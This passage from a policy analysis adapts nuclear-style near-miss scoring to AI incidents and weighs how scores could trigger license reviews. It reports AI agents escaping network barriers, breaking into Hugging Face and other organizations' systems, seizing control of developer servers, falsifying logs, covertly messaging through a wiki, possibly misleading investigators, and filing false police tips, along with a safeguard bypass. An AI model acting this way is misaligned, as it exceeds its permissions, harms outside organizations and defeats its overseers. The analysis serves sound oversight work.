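The second is how much the missing barrier adds to an attempt's chance of success. Under the unfavorable figures for the intrusion, an attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time when agents can reach the internet (0.5 × 0.2). If a working network barrier would cut that to 5 percent, its absence adds 0.05. The assumed reduction is only half because agents found another way out about 47 hours after OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online.

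The score is then:

0.2 attempts a year × 40/365 of a year × 0.05 ≈ 1.1×10⁻³

The actual score is about one in 900. If OpenAI had closed the route after 30 days, the score would have been 8×10⁻⁴. If it had done so within two days of the first warning in late May, the score would have been about 5×10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the actual score.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their original values. The ranges are also assumptions.

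| Input | Original value | Range | Resulting score | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1 | 2.2×10⁻⁴ to 5.5×10⁻³ | 25 |
| Exposure time | 40 days | 40 to 365 days | 1.1×10⁻³ to 1.0×10⁻² | 9 |
| Added chance of success | 0.05 | 0.0025 to 0.1 | 5.5×10⁻⁵ to 2.2×10⁻³ | 40 |

The result is most sensitive to the added chance of success and least sensitive to the exposure time, which is the input with the best evidence. A developer could narrow the range for the added chance by telling agents to try to escape from a replica of its systems, with and without a working network barrier. The attempt rate is harder to measure because it depends on what agents do when nobody has told them to escape.

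Even the exposure time has an uncertain start and end. The flaw was probably there before May 26, when agents are first known to have used it successfully. If the analyst counted from when the flaw first appeared, up to the NRC's limit of one year, the score could rise to 10⁻². One route was repaired on July 5, but if the analyst counted the second route as part of the same condition, the exposure would run until about July 20 and overlap with the intrusion.

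The exposure formula leaves out the possibility that a degraded condition makes a later attack more likely. Reactor analysts don't have this problem, because a diesel generator that spends 40 days out of service doesn't make the next loss of power more likely. But OpenAI trained the model behind the attack while agents had the message board and internet access. Its investigators found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings became more common over part of that training, and that some of them earned rewards, which can reinforce the behavior. Training under the degraded condition may therefore have made a later attack more likely, and that effect would have lasted after the repair.

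Anthropic had a similar condition that lasted longer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an environment for cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. Anthropic dates the earliest resulting incidents to April and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, so the exposure lasted at least 84 days. Under the assumptions used for OpenAI, the score would be about 2.3×10⁻³, twice OpenAI's score.

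Those assumptions may not fit, however. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so an agent that got out would have been no closer to the company's model weights. If the open connection added 0.01 to the chance of success instead of 0.05, the score would be about 5×10⁻⁴, less than half of OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's exposure lasted longer.

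### Twenty visa applications

The visa applications attracted plenty of attention, though they had almost no path to catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model filed one nonimmigrant visa application on the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August. The department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found the activity.

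Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups sensitive forms like these with several other kinds of unintended action on real websites. The company described the real-world impact of these actions as minimal and considered them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. The facts of the visa case support this assessment, though Anthropic has an interest in making it.

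An NRC analyst would probably screen the event out before doing any calculation. The model filled in a real form instead of a practice one, and nothing suggests it was trying to obtain weights or keep itself running. The event would score 1 under ERC and A under the European scheme, where A has a value of 0.

A calculation is still possible if an analyst insists on one. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the model would have gone on to seek lasting copies. No barrier around Anthropic's weights had failed, so suppose that an attempt to take them would have succeeded 5 percent of the time. The unfavorable figure for outsiders failing to shut off the copies stays at 0.2:

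0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁵

More favorable assumptions of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.05 give 5×10⁻⁸. Even the higher result probably overstates the danger, because it is based on a hypothetical path that the event showed no sign of following.

The low score depends on the end state. If the accident were a government office acting on false information from an AI agent, the visa forms would be a much better candidate for a precursor, because the department's own checks were the only remaining safeguard. In the same series of disclosures, another Anthropic model sent a fabricated homicide report to the Philadelphia police. For an end state such as a wrongful arrest, that report would probably score higher than the visa forms, because the police might act on a tip without further contact with the sender.

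The government's reaction didn't match how close each event came to catastrophe. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force called its demand for immediate disclosure "not optional". The demand may have been sensible, but the event that prompted it scores about 1,000 times lower than the Hugging Face intrusion under the unfavorable assumptions.

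### Which results survive a change of assumptions

A fair comparison of the three events requires the same outlook for each. For the 40-day condition, the favorable assumptions for the intrusion imply 0.04 serious attempts a year and an added 0.0025 chance of success.

| Event | Unfavorable assumptions | Favorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| OpenAI's 40-day network failure | 1.1×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |
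| Visa applications | 10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁸ |

The intrusion scores about nine times as high as the network failure in both columns, because the two calculations share most of their assumptions and the shared parts cancel out. With everything else unchanged, serious attempts would have to be more than nine times as common as assumed to reverse the order. A full year of exposure would make the two scores equal.

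Comparing scores from different columns can put events in the wrong order. The network failure under unfavorable assumptions scores 11 times as high as the intrusion under favorable ones. This could easily happen if two companies scored their own events and one was more cautious than the other. A regulator that wanted to rank events would have to set the shared assumptions itself. The visa applications come last in every combination of columns, though only barely in one.

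The absolute level, however, depends on the assumptions. Under the NRC's categories, the intrusion would be a significant precursor with one set of assumptions. With the other, it would be exactly on the lower boundary for an important precursor, and a slightly smaller figure for any barrier would move it into the category below. The evidence from July doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

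The weakest barrier is easier to identify, even without the assumed probabilities. It was the step between a warning and a decision to keep the agents shut down. OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The activity continued after the first two warnings, and after the third the tests restarted within two days. None of the warnings kept the agents from attacking Hugging Face.

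OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the company records how often responders meet that deadline, analysts could use a measured failure rate for this barrier instead of an assumed one.

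## How far the scores could be trusted

The assumed probabilities in a closeness score are written down, so anyone can dispute them. Other errors are harder to see because they arise before an analyst chooses a number. For example, a near miss may never be discovered, or the people who caused it may control the evidence.

### Events that came to light late

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found by the next day that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

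News of an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website took even longer to reach the people affected. On June 19, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. During a review of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell the Australian agency, and then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

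In another case, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective discovered that AI agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

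A regulator adding up scores at the end of June 2026 would have missed all of these events. The missing events are probably more serious than the known ones, because an agent that hides its actions well is both more dangerous and harder to find. Totals based on known events would then be too low, and the error would grow as agents became better at hiding.

Late discovery can also make a score depend on a barrier that nobody has checked. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police learned of an Anthropic model's false homicide tip 81 days after the model submitted it. They looked it up only then, and found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. An analyst scoring the event earlier for an end state such as a wrongful arrest would have had to guess whether a detective had read the tip.

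Regulators could at least estimate how many events they are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The same arithmetic works for two independent searches of a developer's records:

estimated total = (events found by team A × events found by team B) ÷ events found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 events, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30, and together the teams have found 25 different events, so about five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of event, which could easily happen if they search the records with similar AI models.

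### What the investigators at OpenAI could not examine

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented AI near miss so far, but the evidence has large gaps. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data.

METR reports that OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled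 them. Agents had also falsified parts of some records.

The agreed questions left out much of the information needed for a closeness score. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach went. It also excluded the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. An analyst who read the whole report would still have to assume all three probabilities behind the intrusion's illustrative score.

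More access clearly helped. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when OpenAI provided a much fuller set of data. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company decided who investigated and what they saw. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. Both assessments can be right, because a cooperative company can still set terms that leave the most important questions unanswered.

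### How often scorers agree

Two analysts with the same complete file may give it different scores. No study appears to have measured how often analysts agree when they use ERC or the European scheme. The most relevant aviation evidence concerns the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the causes of accidents into categories but doesn't rate how close an event came to being an accident.

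The results for HFACS conflict. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) gave 125 safety professionals, recruited from two-day training workshops, 95 causes from real events to classify, and concluded that the system was reliable. But *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study in military air traffic control, found low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists. The second study's setting, a small working organization, is probably closer to a new AI scoring office than a training workshop is.

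MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of harm ratings for AI incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports on 10 incidents and rated each for 10 types of harm. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. Agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm, but 0.56 on the incidents' risk levels under the EU AI Act.

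The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings, which the researchers compared with ratings from eight language models. On severity, several models agreed with the joint ratings at least as well as two reviewers working alone had agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence for AI raters than it sounds, because a joint rating may be easier to match than one person's first judgment. On the EU's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level after the researchers rewrote its instructions, but they tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them.

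A model can also give different answers about the same incident from one run to the next. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent.

Agreement on closeness could be even lower, because the MIT reviewers were judging harm that had already happened, whereas a closeness score depends on what might have happened next. But the reviewers worked from public reports, and an official analyst should have better evidence.

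Even a small disagreement between analysts can change how an event is classified if its score is near a threshold. Suppose an event's best score is 3×10⁻⁵, and individual analysts typically miss it by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). About 14 percent of analysts would then put the event above a threshold of 10⁻⁴. If four analysts scored it separately and took the geometric mean, the chance of the mean exceeding the threshold would be about 1.4 percent. Averaging would not correct an error that all four shared.

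### Lucky endings and good decisions

Analysts are likely to share the error of treating near misses as successes. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested for this error in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

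Participants read about the same decisions by a mission manager, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure.

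In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and that driving through one carried a 40 percent risk of catastrophic wheel failure. Half of them also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

Some of that confidence could be justified. If the risk of failure really were 40 percent, a rover would survive three storms in a row only 22 percent of the time, so a clean record is some evidence that the estimate is too high. But the participants who had heard about the earlier storms still put the risk at 40 percent and were simply more comfortable with it.

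Anyone who scores an AI near miss knows that the catastrophe did not happen. The NRC's method offers some protection against hindsight, because it assigns equipment that worked during an event its ordinary chance of failing. That helps less with AI barriers, which often have no ordinary failure rate to use. A scoring program could give analysts a record that stops before the outcome is known. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the record might end on July 11, with hundreds of agents attacking and no sign that most of them would stop the next morning.

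The wording of the record can also affect the score. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Hazardous Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took a hazard more seriously when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened than when they saw it as one that had been avoided. A developer that writes the only account of an event could therefore lower the event's score without stating anything false.

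### Why a threatened license may reduce reporting

If a high score could cost a company its license, the company would have a reason to hide the event. A simple model shows how strong that reason could be. Suppose a review costs the company R, and there is a probability q that somebody else reveals a hidden event. If that happens, the company faces the review anyway, plus a penalty P for hiding the event. Reporting is cheaper if:

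R < q × (R + P)

If a review costs $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $450 million. If the chance is 50 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $50 million. These figures are invented, but the chance of discovery may be low for some AI events, since neither organization Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions.

A company can avoid a high score without lying, by searching its old records less thoroughly or interpreting "near miss" narrowly. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to look, and a rule that penalized companies for what they found would discourage further searches. Outside investigators feel this pressure too. METR's team wrote that they were aware their work might deter developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their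 conclusions.

Aviation deals with the problem partly by keeping reports away from the regulator. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes filing a report after he flew through a corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of his instructions, and he thought he had permission to enter. NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

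The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days, but the agency can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders, according to a comparison of reporting systems by TinyFish, a technology company.

The EU's 2014 law on occurrence reporting makes many reports mandatory, but it bars employers from punishing staff for events they reported. National authorities also generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learned about only from a report. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

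These rules mainly protect individuals, but an AI license would belong to a company. Protecting an engineer who reports an escaped agent would copy the aviation rule fairly directly. Protecting the company that developed the agent would be closer to giving an airline immunity for a badly run maintenance department, which would be much harder to defend. A reader of Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, while an AI regulator often sees only what companies disclose.

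The nuclear industry relies more on discovery. Plants must report specified events, and the NRC generally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating site, who work there full time, attend meetings and check equipment. An owner who hides a failed generator therefore takes a considerable risk. In the model above, inspectors raise q, which lowers the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile. To have the same effect at an AI company, inspectors would need to see logs and internal alerts, because walking around a data center would reveal very little about what the agents were doing.

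A change in reporting rules can greatly change the number of reports, as happened in Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law made reporting mandatory and confidential, and protected controllers who reported mistakes from punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, 2003) describes a rise from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. The danger in Danish airspace had obviously not increased 60-fold. But because Denmark introduced the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity together, we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed to the rise.

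A regulator that improves protection for AI developers should expect the total of the scores to rise, even if the developers have not become less safe.

### Who should do the scoring

A developer knows its own systems best and can start work within hours, but it also has an interest in a low score. The favorable and unfavorable assumptions for the Hugging Face intrusion differ by a factor of 100, so a company could choose assumptions that give a low score without inventing any facts.

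An industry exchange would spread lessons but wouldn't remove this conflict. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for sharing AI security incidents. It is backed by an alliance that includes Nvidia, Cisco and more than 100 other organizations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would have to disclose certain events and keep detailed records. But those reports would go to the alliance itself, and TinyFish points out that the draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose. Accascina mainly objects that SAFE has no public body in NASA's role.

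Outside researchers have less reason to favor a low score, and some already rate AI events. METR (2026) rates agent incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for how deceptive it was. Neither scale measures how close an incident came to an accident, but both would help an analyst judge which barriers an agent was likely to attack next.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing the access they need. He wanted dozens of investigators from organizations that aren't trying to build a relationship with the company. Aviation has an independent investigator, the NTSB, which can subpoena evidence after a crash. It doesn't issue or revoke licenses, so its findings don't directly decide whether anyone keeps theirs.

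METR has proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, deeper investigations of the most serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed. They would ask whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. The answers could replace some of the guesses in a closeness score with measurements. But a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a regulator would need a provisional score.

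Kara's proposal for GovAI also addresses the incentives by recommending a pilot *safe harbor*, which would shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. He would also require developers to plan fixes for what went wrong, with later checks that the fixes were made. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protecting companies from liability arising from their reports, since fear of legal exposure makes them reluctant to disclose.

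A safe harbor could undermine the scores if an early report protected a company from any review, because companies would have the most reason to report their most dangerous events quickly and then ignore them. A narrower version, modeled on the FAA's rule, would spare a company a fine if it reported promptly but still let the regulator record the event and require repairs. A pilot program would show whether companies consider that enough protection to report.

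The regulator should probably issue the final score, because it can set the same assumptions for every company. It shouldn't have to rely on the developer for the facts. An independent team with a legal right to the records could establish which barriers failed, and the developer could comment before publication, as plant owners do in the NRC's program. The team should also rescore a random sample of the events that developers dismissed as minor, because a company will object to a score that is too high, but nobody has a reason to challenge one that is too low.

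## How a score could trigger a license review

### What a high score does at the NRC

A high score for a reactor event mainly affects who investigates it. The NRC doesn't suspend a reactor's license because of the score. The NRC (2023) sets out the procedure in Management Directive 8.3, its internal rules for responding to significant events. For many events, regional experts carry out a special inspection or a larger augmented inspection, sometimes with help from headquarters. These experts may have inspected the same plant before.

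The NRC can send an *incident investigation team* to the most serious events. A senior manager leads the team, which reports to the agency's top staff official. Its members should have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. The team normally has 45 days to deliver its report, and it must examine the NRC's own conduct as well as the plant owner's.

To choose a response, staff first check whether the event meets any of several conditions, such as the loss of a safety function or repeated failures of safety equipment. If it does, they estimate the CCDP. The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) requires the regional office to bring in headquarters if the estimate is 10⁻⁵ or higher. The CCDP ranges for the teams overlap, so managers can choose a larger or smaller team depending on how uncertain the estimate is.

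Managers can also decide to send a team without using a risk figure. They can consider sending the top-level team to an event that is "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". Staff should rely on criteria like this one when the risk models can't produce a reliable figure, which would be the case for most frontier AI events today.

An incident investigation team is not allowed to judge whether the owner broke the rules or whether the reactor can restart. A regional administrator with serious safety concerns can issue a *confirmatory action letter*, which records the owner's commitments. These can include keeping the reactor shut down until the NRC agrees to a restart.

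Inspection colors have a slower effect. The NRC's oversight process, introduced in 2000, sorts plants into five columns. A plant with only Green results stays in the first column and gets routine inspections. White, Yellow and Red findings move it into later columns, which bring more inspections and attention from more senior officials, and a plant in the fifth column may not operate. But the colors are based on the owner's failings, so even a very close call like the Robinson fire can lead to nothing worse than White.

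The system also depends on inspectors finding problems. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes a March 2026 vote for a leaner process that, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Inspection findings account for about half of the last decade's precursors, so the NRC may now discover fewer precursors.

Significant precursors also appear in the NRC's reports to Congress, but an entry there doesn't oblige a plant to do anything. To suspend a license, the NRC has to issue a separate order that states the violation or hazard, and the owner can demand a hearing. The order can take effect at once if public safety requires it, and the owner can then challenge the order for lack of adequate evidence.

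### What permission a developer could lose

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires a license to train or deploy a frontier model, so developers have no license that could be revoked. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government. The legal and policy journal Just Security points out that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, and that the president could not have imposed it without authority from Congress.

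In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He notes that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is probably the closest existing equivalent to losing a license to deploy.

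Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they complied with the rules of a new evaluation program in the Department of Energy. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, "deploy" includes open-source releases, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

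This permission would depend on the developer taking part and handing over information, so a near miss alone would not stop a cooperative developer. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader power on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the law would let the government block a commercial release, or training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

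Officials would need some way to decide which incidents suggest an unacceptable risk, so a closeness score could connect the duty to disclose with the power to block. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Under such a law, a developer could face different triggers in different states.

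### The June 2026 withdrawal

The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that summer. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the company to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

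The stated reason was national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a license when the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

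A safeguard bypass that had hurt no one apparently prompted the order. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic later explained that the government had reviewed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code demonstrating a vulnerability. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. The company has an interest in that account, but the press reports that Mayer Brown summarizes also describe a bypass and mention no victims.

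So a developer has already lost its ability to deploy, at least for a while, over an event that caused no harm. Nobody published an estimate of how close the event came to an accident, and accounts differ on this. According to press reports, the bypass gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic saw only minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a bypass.

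Anthropic's argument resembles the subtraction used to calculate ΔCDP. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the bypass adds little to the total risk, even though the safeguard failed. A regulator could test that claim by giving the same task to other models.

The department exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

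### Three ways to write a trigger

A law could tie a review to a closeness score in several ways. The three example designs here use the earlier illustrative scores for copies of a model that run for 30 days beyond anyone's control.

In the simplest design, the regulator opens a license review whenever an event scores at or above a fixed probability threshold, such as the 10⁻³ the NRC uses to define a significant precursor.

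Classifying events by which barriers held requires no probabilities. An event could go in class A if it was on a path to the end state and nothing the developer ran stopped it. It would go in class B if one of the developer's barriers stopped it after another had failed, and in class C if the first barrier held or the event was not on a path to the end state. Class A would lead to a license review, class B to a mandatory repair plan, and class C to a database entry.

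The third design is a short list of events that always lead to a review, whatever their score:

- Someone copies a model's weights without permission.
- An agent runs commands on another organization's computers without permission.
- An agent takes administrator control of one of the developer's own systems.
- Agents keep running for more than 30 days after a network or monitoring barrier has failed.

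The designs give these results for the three scored events:

| Event and range of scores | Threshold 10⁻³ | Threshold 10⁻⁴ | Threshold 10⁻⁵ | Barrier class | Short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Uncertain | Review | Review | A: review | Review |
| OpenAI's 40-day network failure, 1.1×10⁻⁵ to 1.1×10⁻³ | Uncertain | Uncertain | Review | B: repair plan | Review |
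| Visa applications, 5×10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | No review | No review | Uncertain | C: record only | No review |

"Uncertain" means the event would lead to a review under the unfavorable assumptions but not under the favorable ones. With a threshold of 10⁻³, a hundredfold uncertainty changes the outcome for both OpenAI events. Lowering the threshold settles the outcome for those events but makes the visa applications uncertain. Every threshold between 5×10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² leaves at least one of the three outcomes uncertain, except for a narrow range just above 10⁻⁵.

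The regulator could remove the ambiguity by always using the high end of the range. Companies would then know whether a score would trigger a review, but the scores would be no more accurate. This rule would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

The barrier class doesn't change when the probabilities do. If OpenAI proved that its own time limit had stopped most of the agents on July 12, the intrusion would still be in class A, because Hugging Face had to cut off the rest. The wording of the trigger matters, though. If the trigger were a red score under the European aviation scheme, the intrusion would lead to a review as an X1 but not as an X3, depending on which barrier the analyst thought had stopped it. Class A also ignores how strong the outside barriers were, so an event that any competent website administrator would have stopped could be in the same class as one that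 only luck stopped.

The short list would have worked fastest. On July 5, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, the third event on the list. With a 24-hour reporting deadline, a regulator would have known by July 6, a day before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests and five days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. An analyst would probably still have been collecting the facts for a closeness score at that point.

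This is partly hindsight, since a list written after these events will include them. A list can also miss a new kind of event, which is presumably one reason the NRC's criteria include events that nobody understands well.

An entry worded too broadly could also cause constant reviews. Anthropic warns that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow bypasses, so an entry covering all bypasses would include many like the one from June. An entry limited to methods that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities would be more practical. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would not have qualified.

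### Needless reviews and missed warnings

A simple model shows what a regulator gives up by moving a probability threshold. Suppose the regulator receives reports of 200 events a year. Five have a true score of 10⁻³ and deserve a review, and the other 195 have a true score of 10⁻⁵. Analysts' estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale).

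| Review at or above | Needless reviews per year | Serious events missed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 31 | 0.8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 98 | 0.1 |

With the highest threshold, the regulator misses half of the serious events. Lowering it to 10⁻⁴ adds about 16 needless reviews for each additional serious event caught, and lowering it again to 10⁻⁵ adds about 98 for each further one.

Improving the evidence behind a score helps more than adjusting the threshold. If analysts' scores were typically off by only a factor of three, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would produce about four needless reviews a year and miss 0.1 serious events. A regulator might therefore gain more by specifying which logs developers must keep than by debating the threshold at length.

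Whether 16 needless reviews are too many depends on what a review involves. That number is probably acceptable for catching one more serious event if a few investigators spend two weeks reading logs while the company keeps working, but it is far too many if each review stops the company's work. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

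### Evidence to open a review and evidence to suspend

A trigger is therefore much easier to defend if it only opens a review. A credible report of a listed event, or a score whose high end crosses the threshold, should be enough, even if the developer disputes it. The NRC chooses its inspection teams using similarly incomplete information. An AI regulator would gain the right to see logs and interview staff, and the developer could keep operating during the review.

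Suspension needs stronger evidence, and the regulator should have to collect it independently of the developer. The evidence should show which barriers failed and that they are still missing or unreliable. It should also show that the risk remains unacceptable even under favorable but reasonable assumptions, so that the decision doesn't depend on one disputed guess. The regulator should explain why a narrower order would not be enough.

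A closeness score can't meet this standard alone, because it describes the day of the event and not the developer's current safeguards.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why the scope of an order matters. A regulator would have had good grounds to stop the test and the use of the model mainly responsible, as OpenAI eventually did. Suspending ChatGPT would have been much harder to justify, because the failures were in the testing systems.

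Some cases will be too urgent for a full investigation. A law could let the regulator order a short suspension on weaker evidence, perhaps for 14 days. The suspension would expire unless the regulator proved its case to a judge or an independent panel. The June withdrawal lasted longer than 14 days, and neither the company nor the public received a detailed written explanation at the start.

### Arguments for and against a trigger

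A trigger is useful mainly because it lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt. It also allows a graded response. In June, the government went from a report about a bypass to a worldwide shutdown in a single step. Under a graded system, it could have demanded the evidence, tested whether other models found the same flaws, and restricted only the abilities that worried it.

A score with a hundredfold range is far too uncertain to prove that a company is dangerous, and critics can cite that uncertainty against any legal use, but the score can still help a regulator decide how closely to look. The NRC uses scores only in this way, so it can tolerate large disagreements like the one over Robinson. An AI regulator could do the same by using the short list to open reviews and the score to decide how many investigators to send.

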